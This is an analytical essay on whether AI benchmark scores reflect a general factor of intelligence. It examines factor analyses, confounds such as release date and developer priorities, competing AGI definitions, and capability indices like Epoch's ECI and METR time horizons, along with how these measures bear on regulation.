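Krakauer collected results for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in these models' scores.

He then divided the models by release date and analysed their scores on the four benchmarks other than science. The first component captured 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% from September 2024 onwards. The last period began when developers started to release models that reason at length before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1. Krakauer suggests that developers had stopped following the same approach and begun to specialise.

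The 64% comes from only four models, however. Even if the four benchmarks had nothing in common, the first component would account for about 60% of the variation on average, because four models can differ from one another in only a few ways. So 64% is equally weak evidence that a general factor had declined and that one still existed. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test.

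Krakauer has better evidence for a smaller decline. On all five benchmarks, the first component fell from 92% to 77% between the first two of those periods, with seven models in each. Both figures are well above chance, since the first component exceeded about 58% in only one in 20 of his random shuffles of the scores. No second component passed the same test in any period he could check. The fall could be an accident of which 14 models had complete scores. When he added models one at a time, he found a statistically significant change in early 2024, but he warns that this test may not distinguish a change in structure from the general upward trend.

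Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from the scores and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a sign that, apart from the general factor, skills trade off against one another. But the subtraction would produce negative correlations even if no skill came at the expense of another. The five benchmarks count almost equally in his general factor, so subtracting it is much like restating each score as a distance above or below the model's own average. Those five distances add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on others. If the distances are equally spread out on each benchmark, their correlations average −0.25. Some individual pairs were far more negative, such as −0.80 for school arithmetic and graduate science, and may reflect more than the effect of the subtraction.

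Zhu's more recent data come from a leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026 and include 96 versions of models with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Some of these were the same model with different settings for how much it reasons. The first component captured 79% of the variation, and parallel analysis supported only one factor. The four benchmarks that imitate professional work or tasks with many steps did not form a factor of their own.

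Summarizing the scores in one number lost some information. Zhu tried to predict each work benchmark from the other 11. The average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation in scores, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, though those fit the data less well.

If the general factor had continued to break up after 2024, we might expect the first component to explain well below 79% of the variance by July 2026. But Zhu's sample mixes older and newer models, which tends to strengthen correlations.

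### Why benchmarks may correlate so strongly

Suppose coding and mathematics scores are uncorrelated among models released in the same year. Within each year, scores on both tests have a standard deviation of 5, and the average on both is 40 in the first year, 60 in the second and 80 in the third. If we combine equal numbers of models from all three years, the two tests correlate at 0.91. Almost all of that correlation comes from newer models being better at both.

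Real samples cover even longer periods. Epoch AI cites a benchmark with results for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank the newer model above the older one. Psychologists avoid a similar problem by comparing children of the same age, since 15-year-olds would beat 5-year-olds at both vocabulary and arithmetic.

Researchers can estimate how much of each score a model's release date predicts, then analyse what is left. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, does something similar with model size, measured in parameters (adjustable values), using 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning tasks.

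| Study | Adjusted for | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variation | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of the variation that tests have in common | 75% | 60% |
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The correlations weaken but don't disappear. Kearns's adjusted figure of 0.48 is about as high as the average for human tests. The drop Zhu found is uncertain, because the plausible range runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

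These adjustments matter to people who disagree about which skills to test. If Ann and Ben each rank models by their average score on a different set of five tests, they will order about 14% of pairs of models differently when the correlation between tests is 0.64, and about 19% when it is 0.48. The choice of tests therefore matters more to a company choosing between models of similar size than to someone comparing a small model with a large one.

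Adjusting for date or size can also remove too much. Newer models are better partly because developers have found better training methods, and Zhu acknowledges that the adjustment removes this real progress too. Kearns goes further than Zhu and argues that the dominant factor in his data, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, was a stand-in for model size. But size predicted less than half of the differences between models on that factor. Even a perfect correlation with size wouldn't show that the factor isn't a real ability, since larger models might have more of that ability.

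His own results point to another explanation. The factor's share fell from 72% to 41% when he added model size to the analysis and also rescaled the scores to stretch out differences near the top and bottom. When he only rescaled the scores, the largest factor again had 41%, so rescaling alone was enough to remove the dominant factor. In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling had the opposite effect, raising the first factor's share from 75% to 92%. A figure for the strength of the general factor in AI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers scaled the scores.

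Many models are also closely related. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and noted that many were modified or merged versions of a few originals. Suppose a leaderboard lists 100 slightly altered copies of a strong model and 100 of a weak one. If the strong model is better at two tests, those tests will correlate strongly across the 200 entries, although the entries represent only two distinct models. But removing related models doesn't always weaken the general factor. When Zhu kept one version of each model, the first factor's share rose to 90%.

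Hardy and colleagues tried six possible structures for the abilities. The one that predicted missing answers most accurately had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They also found that who had submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's basic design did.

Even unrelated models learn from much of the same text. A developer that adds more of the web to its training data adds text about law, medicine and cooking at the same time, so its model may improve in all three without a single ability causing the improvement.

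Another difficulty is that many models have no score on many benchmarks, because testing costs money and nobody tests old models on every new benchmark. Burnham filled each gap with a weighted average from the five models whose other scores were most similar. This is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that models with similar scores on some tests will have similar scores on others, which is partly what the analysis is meant to find out. Krakauer and Zhu instead left models with missing scores out of their main analyses. That avoids guessing, but the sample then depends on which models people chose to test.

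People choose the benchmarks as well. A test that all current models pass, or all fail, can't help compare them, so researchers look for tests that separate them. If researchers also expect the newest models to do best, they may suspect a fault in any test that ranks an old model first. Burnham points to a bias in the other direction, since benchmarks on which leading models do badly tend to attract attention. It isn't clear which bias is stronger.

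### Deep and contingent explanations

None of this explains why one dimension captures so much. Burnham describes two possibilities. In a *deep* world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve the model only by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In a *contingent* world, each ability needs separate work, and models improve at many things together because customers want many abilities and developers pay to improve them all.

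AI abilities have developed separately at some times and together at others. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Later, language models trained only to predict text from the web began to beat specialised programs at many language tasks, without separate work on each task.

Burnham treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic worked hard on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. He sees somewhat stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if one ability determined performance on every task. But he allows that specialised training might also improve unrelated skills.

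To distinguish the two explanations, he suggests testing models on an unusual task they weren't trained for. If the deep explanation is right, the models that are best in general should also be best at the unusual task. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models versions of three tests that psychologists use to assess people's thinking. The models' overall results correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But their results on one of the tests, a set of pattern puzzles shown as pictures, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With ten models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The puzzles may also have tested the ability to interpret images more than reasoning, because models generally did worse with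 images than with text.

A more direct test is to train a model on one skill and see what happens to the others. Burnell and colleagues had some indirect evidence of this kind. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). The individual scores suggest that this apparent trade-off from training depended on model size. The smallest InstructGPT model scored 4.0 below average at predicting text, while a GPT-3 model of the same size without the extra training scored only 0.5 below. Both of the largest InstructGPT models scored slightly higher than the largest GPT-3. Instruction training may therefore have made small models worse at predicting text without harming large ones, though these models could have differed in other ways too.

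Researchers could also give every model the same training on a task before comparing them. A model might do badly at tax questions only because its developer left them out of its training. If the rankings on different tasks became more alike after this shared training, that would suggest that much of the earlier disagreement came from what developers had chosen to train their models on. Whatever made some models better after equal training would be a good candidate for a deep ability. It might simply be the size of the model and the amount of its earlier training.

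Both explanations could be partly right. Training on mathematics might help with physics and coding but not with recognising faces. Developers would then improve some abilities as a side effect of training others, but would have to train the rest separately.

### When customers shape the correlations

A simple example shows how much the contingent explanation would matter. Suppose four developers build models that can do coding and mathematics. The two skills have nothing in common, and each unit of money buys one point in one of them. Two developers have 60 units to spend and two have 120. Their customers want both skills, so each developer splits its money fairly evenly, spending slightly more on one.

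| Developer | Budget | Coding and maths scores if customers want both | Coding and maths scores if each customer wants only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 35 and 25 | 60 and 0 |
| Q | 60 | 25 and 35 | 0 and 60 |
| R | 120 | 65 and 55 | 120 and 0 |
| S | 120 | 55 and 65 | 0 and 120 |

When customers want both skills, scores in coding and mathematics correlate at 0.80, and a researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that one ability produced both. The correlation is −0.82 when half the developers serve customers who want only coding and the other half serve customers who want only mathematics. The two cases differ only in what customers want; the technology and budgets are the same.

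The two skills are positively correlated because budgets differ more than priorities do. Without P and Q in the first case, the correlation between the skills would be −1, since R and S have equal budgets and each can improve one skill only by spending less on the other.

In a fully deep world, customers' wishes would make much less difference, because a developer that set out only to improve a system's mathematics would improve its programming as well. How far values have shaped the correlations among AI benchmarks is therefore itself a factual question, and nobody can answer it from a table of scores.

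This is a problem for anyone who wants to define general intelligence in machines as Spearman did in people, by finding which abilities correlate. Developers choose which skills to train partly based on what customers will pay for. If the contingent explanation is even partly right, those skills will tend to correlate. A researcher who then defines intelligence by the general factor they find may be putting customers' preferences into the definition, even without making a value judgement about which skills matter.

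Definitions of AGI could have the same effect. If developers all targeted the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues chose, and the richer developers made more progress on all ten, the abilities would correlate across models. The correlation would look like evidence that the ten belonged together, but it might only exist because developers had aimed at the same list.

Values influence human abilities too, as families' priorities may have done in Usenge. But parents and schools work with brains they didn't design. Psychologists have also found positive correlations between abilities in many countries that have different ideas about what children should learn, so one community's priorities are unlikely to explain them all. AI has no comparable range of independent cases, because the leading developers compete for many of the same customers, train on much of the same text and report results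 on many of the same benchmarks.

The correlations are still facts, and people with different values would calculate the same 0.80 for the four developers. But they couldn't infer from that number how coding and mathematics would be related if customers had wanted something else. Finding out would require experiments in which developers trained otherwise identical models for different purposes.

Burnham expects models to keep improving at most things under either explanation, as long as developers have enough money and data to train for all of them. If the contingent explanation is right, though, developers have to pay for every improvement. If investment fell, one company might keep paying for better coding and another for better medical advice. Ann and Ben could ignore their different values when they ranked most models the same way, but they might then disagree about which company had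 built the more intelligent model.

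## Whether human abilities are the right template for machines

If developers' priorities help produce the correlations among AI benchmarks, researchers can't safely get a list of the abilities that make up general intelligence from AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues got theirs from people instead, because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They borrowed the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human cognitive abilities, which now guides almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals. Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who built that model, co-authored their definition.

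### How the AGI score works

Hendrycks and colleagues list narrower skills for each of ten abilities and give sample tasks, many of which they adapted from tests for people. A model can earn up to 10 points per ability.

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the goals of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
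| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a two-week trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put some nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
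| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The definition describes tasks but doesn't specify a set of questions, so people can grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time. Two graders could therefore give the same model different total scores.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website, although developers had released much stronger ones. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) say that ordinary engineering could close most of the gaps and that only lasting memory needs a breakthrough. Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer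 models had made him more confident.

### What comes from people and what the researchers chose

Evidence about people supports the idea that mental skills cluster into broad abilities, but it doesn't show which of them a machine needs. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), McGrew's version of the model lists 16 broad abilities, and the AGI definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs. That aim is reasonable, but sight and hearing still account for 20 points, and one speed test is drawing circles with a mouse. A well-educated blind adult would lose most of the visual processing points.

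The number of abilities is also partly a choice. McGrew's list counts storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, while the AGI definition counts them as two. Psychologists have since separated them too, so the split isn't arbitrary. But if we average the two scores and count them as one ability, GPT-5 gets 55 points out of 90, or 61% instead of 57%. Even with equal weights, then, the overall score depends on how the abilities are divided.

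Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights for the ten abilities could be reasonable. Their weights within each ability are far from equal. A natural-sounding voice is worth 3 points and planning is worth 1, though no study of people shows that a natural-sounding voice is three times as important as planning.

The researchers also compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. If that is right, a model's lowest score would summarise its ability better than the total, and by that measure GPT-5 would be no improvement on GPT-4, because both scored zero for memory storage. The researchers warn that a model with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

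The standard is also a choice. A score of 100% requires mastering everything on the list, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is more than a college degree implies. The sample questions are in English, and one requires naming the US president. Another task is to generate a short video of someone typing, which few educated adults could make without a camera.

Aguilera Briones makes much the same distinction. Psychologists developed their model of human abilities without any verdict about AI in mind, so it is hard to accuse them of designing it to produce one. The choices about how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and who may certify a result all came later, and people who use the score should disclose them.

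Some critics object to the list of ten abilities. The blog post *a bad definition of agi* describes a language model that made a change its user had asked for and then, when the user asked for its opinion, said the change was a terrible idea. The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives you the haircut you wanted and then tells you you look awful. Most people have something that stops them from doing this, and it isn't obvious which of the ten abilities would cover it.

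The ADeLe Team object that the AGI score has no general scales of difficulty, so a model's percentage doesn't help much in predicting how it will do on a new task. Their own method predicts this by comparing the abilities a question requires with the model's record. They tested it with 15 models on unfamiliar kinds of task. Given one question that a model got right and one it got wrong, the method rated the first as the likelier success between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model. They found that it matters little which list of abilities researchers start with, as long as they check how well it predicts. If so, part of the argument over which abilities to include is factual.

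### A second list from the same source

Google DeepMind also started from research on people, but its list is different. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions. It adds two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition. Mathematics and literacy have no category of their own. Speed accounts for a tenth of the AGI score but isn't one of DeepMind's faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

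The two teams don't necessarily disagree about human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues relied mainly on which test scores rise and fall together, while DeepMind's researchers also used brain imaging, studies of patients and laboratory experiments. Anyone who says machines should match human abilities still has to decide how to divide those abilities up.

DeepMind's researchers are cautious about using human abilities as a template for machines. They think some parts of human cognition probably won't matter for machines, and they note that machines already have abilities people lack, such as taking in text without seeing or hearing it. They propose judging a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it.

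They also avoid a total score. They would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and calculate the percentage it outperforms on each faculty. They describe a system that is above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten.

Suppose that scores on the ten faculties follow a bell curve and every pair correlates at 0.5 across people, which is about average for mental tests. We can treat each of a person's scores as the sum of a part shared by all ten and a separate part that varies just as much. The person is above the median on everything only if the shared part, with its sign reversed, is lower than all ten separate parts. Each of these 11 numbers is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is 1 in 11. It would be 1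 in 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated and 1 in 2 if they correlated perfectly. How demanding the standard is therefore depends on how strongly people's abilities correlate.

### When the same test measures different things

Psychologists say a test has *measurement invariance* across two populations when it measures the same thing in the same way in both, so that people with the same ability get the same score on average, whichever population they belong to. A spring scale fails a similar condition between Earth and the Moon. If it reads one kilogram for a bag of flour on Earth, it would read about a sixth of that on the Moon. It would rank bags correctly in either place, but we couldn't compare a reading from the Moon with one from Earth.

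A simple model of a test is

score = starting level + loading × ability + chance

Researchers check for invariance by asking whether the same tests group together in both populations and whether the loadings and starting levels match. If the starting levels differ, comparing scores between the populations is misleading. Suppose people's scores on a test are 20 plus 10 times their ability, while models' scores are 50 plus 10 times theirs because the models' training data included many of the answers. A person who scores 70 then has an ability of 5, and a model with the same score has an ability of 2.

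Visual puzzles may have the opposite problem and understate a model's reasoning. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, people work out which shape is missing from a grid. Most can see the shapes easily, so their scores mainly reflect reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people when given the images, but scored 15 to 40 points higher when given descriptions in words, which put them above most people. For those models, the test seems to have measured visual perception as well as reasoning. But a description may also make a puzzle easier, because whoever wrote it has already picked out the parts that matter.

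Tests can also group differently for AI models than for people. Human abilities group in ways that are stable over time, and researchers have found similar groupings in France, Spain and the United States. The ADeLe Team argue that we can't expect the same of AI, because developers keep producing new kinds of system. Factors reflect how test-takers differ, and models may not differ in the ways people do.

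The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 can't show whether the ten human abilities are separate in models. Seven of the ten scores rose from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and three stayed the same, so the seven correlate perfectly. But with only two models, any two abilities whose scores both differ between the models must have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1.

If people use the AGI score as a checklist of tasks that a model can do, the ten abilities don't need to exist inside the model. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to find out whether AI systems have the same underlying abilities as people, and for that they need evidence that the tests measure those abilities in machines.

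### People and models on one scale

A direct way to check whether people and models fit the same pattern is to analyse their scores together. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In 2026 other researchers added nine groups of people to the index, including average adults, skilled generalists, subject experts and committees of experts.

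A single scale of ability didn't work for ranking people and models together. On such a scale, whoever ranks higher should do at least as well on every test, apart from luck. Most people get nearly everything right on some abstract puzzles that are hard for many models. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each, skilled generalists got 22% right, slightly less than expected from guessing, while experts got 81% and the best model got 95%. The generalists did better than many models on the puzzles but worse on the science questions, so a single scale can't place them above or below those models.

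The researchers therefore gave each test-taker four scores, for fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks) and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four skills, and the expected result rises with

(sum over the four skills of weight × skill) − difficulty

The four scales predicted held-out results far better than a single scale did. But the formula used with them lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but their calculations didn't produce a stable answer.

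The researchers' table of test-takers and benchmarks was only 6% full, with about six scores for each test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of scales, so the researchers assumed that each new model in a family was probably better than the one before. They also required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every skill, and committees to be at least as good as their members.

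The requirement about experts is questionable. A chemist surely knows more chemistry than a generalist but isn't necessarily better at abstract puzzles. By ruling out such trade-offs, the researchers built a little of the positive manifold into their results for people, so those results can't count as evidence for it.

With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the four scales, but four of the runs placed the groups of people differently. The placements differed most on long practical tasks, for which there were only a handful of human results. They also differed on fluid intelligence, where the best models were probably above the average adult in six runs and below in the other four. Both versions fitted the data equally well, so the analysis is good evidence that one scale isn't enough, but weak evidence about where people belong on the four.

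The researchers finished their analysis at the end of August 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The new model did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that grew out of Chollet's puzzles. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, had scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software suited to OpenAI's models. It used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels.

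People's advantage on abstract puzzles may therefore be temporary. If models came to beat people at puzzles as well as science, a single scale could rank models above people on both kinds of test. The scale would fail again if it included tests on which people still did better.

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% also raises the question of what counts as giving a person and a machine the same test. With the standard software, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, while OpenAI's version also preserves the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so letting a model do the same seems fair. But models are harder to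 compare if each company supplies its own software. Chollet accepts this "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

Hendrycks and colleagues are less willing than DeepMind's researchers to give credit for workarounds. They call it a "capability contortion" when a model uses a very long working memory to make up for having no lasting one. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on projects that last for weeks, and both claims can be tested. DeepMind's researchers would judge only how well a system keeps track of information, whatever mechanism it uses.

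### Achievement and intelligence

Some researchers think that even a perfect score on tests like these wouldn't show intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, define it as the maximum capacity to achieve a novel goal. They contrast this with achievement, what someone has learned to do through teaching or practice, and expertise, exceptional skill gained through long practice. They concluded that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but there was much less evidence of intelligence.

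There is good evidence that practice can raise a person's score without raising the ability behind it. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two students who practised for about 250 hours reached 68 and 82 digits. But other researchers found that training people to remember digits didn't even help them remember letters. In another study, people took an advanced version of Raven's puzzles three times and got about two more of the 36 questions right each time. Later studies suggest that people who retake the test become more familiar with it, not better at reasoning.

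AI developers often train models on questions similar or identical to those in the tests, and they may also include test questions by accident in the enormous amounts of text they use. By this standard, much of the AGI score looks like achievement. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points for general knowledge, literacy and mathematics, which its training material covered extensively.

The weakness in this argument is that intelligence tests for people also reward learning. Gignac and Szodorai themselves use a vocabulary question as an example of a good item, yet nobody can work out what "ambiguous" means without having seen or heard it before. They could reply that people who grow up speaking the same language hear many of the same words, so those who know more of them have probably learned better from similar experience. A language model has read far more than any person could, so its vocabulary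 is much weaker evidence of how well it learns, and the test isn't measurement invariant. This objection is better than lack of novelty because it explains why a vocabulary test can be fair to people and still be misleading when given to machines.

Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, also distrusts high scores that come from practice. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the ability to generalise from a few examples to new tasks as "a core aspect of intelligence". But Gignac and Szodorai think he puts too much emphasis on learning, which is only one of many human abilities. If two systems solve a puzzle that is equally new to both, but one has practised on a million related puzzles and the other on ten, Chollet would rank the second higher, while Gignac and Szodorai would have no reason to rank either above the other.

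Gignac and Szodorai also reject human-level performance as a definition of AGI. They argue that a general factor can exist at any level of ability, because researchers have found general factors in dogs and orangutans. They define AGI as whatever AI systems' scores on many varied tests have in common. This definition would make the word mean the same in both fields, but under it a group of very weak systems, such as the invented H, I and J, could show AGI.

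### Is the demand for new tasks a factual claim?

Part of the disagreement is factual, such as whether a model that answers familiar questions can also handle unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording test questions to find out. Gignac and Szodorai report that in people, intelligence predicts a wide range of life outcomes better than any particular achievement does. If the same is true of models, anyone who wants a model for many purposes has a reason to test it on new tasks, however they define intelligence.

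The importance of new tasks also depends on how often they come up. Suppose one model succeeds at 95% of familiar tasks and 20% of new ones, while another succeeds at 75% and 60%. The first succeeds more often overall if fewer than a third of the tasks are new. Even if they agree on all these figures, an office that processes the same forms every day should probably choose the first model, and a laboratory that investigates new diseases should probably choose the second.

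Suppose a model could do everything anyone asked of it because it had practised every kind of task. Gignac and Szodorai would have to say that it had shown only expertise. Further testing couldn't prove them wrong, because their definition requires novelty. Someone who called the model intelligent would be using the word differently, or would value what it could do more than how it learned.

Supporters of novel tests can reply that no such model is possible, because the world keeps producing problems that nobody has practised. This is a strong factual reply, but it shows only that a system needs some ability to deal with new problems, not that it has to learn from as few examples as a person does. Each new surgeon has to train for years because people can't copy their experience to one another, whereas a company can train a model once, at great expense, and then run millions of copies. The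 company may not care how much practice the model needed, but this matters a great deal to a psychologist studying how children learn so much from so little.

People who accept GPT-6 Astra's score disagree about what it shows. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on its 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, while the people who built the test said they were not claiming AGI. ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a model makes in each game but not the practice it had before the test. Chollet's definition counts both, so someone who accepts it could agree that Astra plays unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people and still want to know how much training it took.

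## How the choice of measure affects decisions about AI

Governments that want to regulate the most capable models, and companies that have promised to stop at a certain level of ability, have to choose a measure and act on it while researchers still disagree about what GPT-6 Astra's score shows. The details of that measure then help determine which models companies release, delay or never build.

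### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an obvious candidate, because it puts models from different years and companies on one scale. Building it involves three steps:

1. Choose the benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for ones that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used". A benchmark is saturated when the leading models get nearly everything right. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score.
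2. Fit a curve that links each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty to the model's result.
3. Choose the units. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the equation for the second step:

expected result = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is how quickly scores improve as capability increases. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the known results. The original analysis used 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

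These results can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. The predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI therefore needs two anchor models to fix the scale, just as Celsius needs the freezing and boiling points of water. The choice of anchors is harmless because it changes the numbers without changing any comparison between models.

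The list of benchmarks matters more. Preferring economically valuable tests is partly a judgement about what AI is for, and a model gets no credit for abilities that none of the tests cover. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. A law that applied only above a certain ECI could therefore miss a system that was very good at designing viruses but poor at everything else.

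Giving each model a single number is a simplification, but the equation accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. This fit can't show that the benchmarks are the right ones.

### Whether progress is speeding up

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that the data don't establish this, because the size of each step comes from the assumed curve.

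Suppose four successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark. On Epoch AI's S-shaped curve, each model's ability is the same distance above the one before, so progress is steady. If we assume instead that scores rise in a straight line with ability until they reach 100%, the gains are 23, 15 and 7 percentage points, so progress is slowing down. Both assumptions put the models in the same order. Lewis notes that both fitted the real data about equally well when Epoch AI's researchers tried them.

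He considers this a fairly minor problem in practice, because reasonable curves give much the same overall picture. He worries more that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, real progress could slow while results kept rising at the same rate. Epoch AI's method can distinguish this from steady progress only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness.

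Another popular measure seems to show much faster progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, if a model with a one-hour horizon improved by 15 points a year, its horizon would reach 8 hours after one year, 64 after two and 512 after three. The same improvement would appear as a straight line on a graph of the ECI and as a steep upward curve on a graph of time horizons.

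Measuring capability in hours also has odd implications, though hours may seem a more natural unit than ECI points. The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to time horizon, that one update added more capability than all previous AI progress. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them. If so, an exponential rise in time horizons might reflect steady improvement in the models.

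The ECI and METR's time horizons both started rising faster in 2024, but Lewis suspects that the two measures may share a flaw, in which case their agreement would not independently confirm that progress accelerated. Around then, developers began releasing models that reason at length, and researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning that suited those models. The ECI benchmarks released from 2024 onwards were about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. METR's tasks also change from short software actions to longer projects, where small gains on each step add up to large gains overall. Lewis accepts that this evidence is far from conclusive, since the benchmarks could have become steeper while the ECI still measured the models correctly.

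For policy, his argument matters most when a rule depends on the rate of progress. A rule that applied to every model above an ECI of 180 would only require the models to be in the right order. But a rule that applied whenever annual progress doubled would depend on the size of the differences between scores, so it might take effect under one reasonable scale but not another.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

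In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure to use in slowing AI development. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict a huge collection of text. He wants developers to compare their models by how well each predicts text it wasn't trained on.

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the correct token probability *p*, its loss for that token is −ln(*p*). The pretraining loss is the average of these losses, and *perplexity* is *e* raised to that average. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

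According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for that model.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki calling such a measure "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone for that progress is a replacement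 for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

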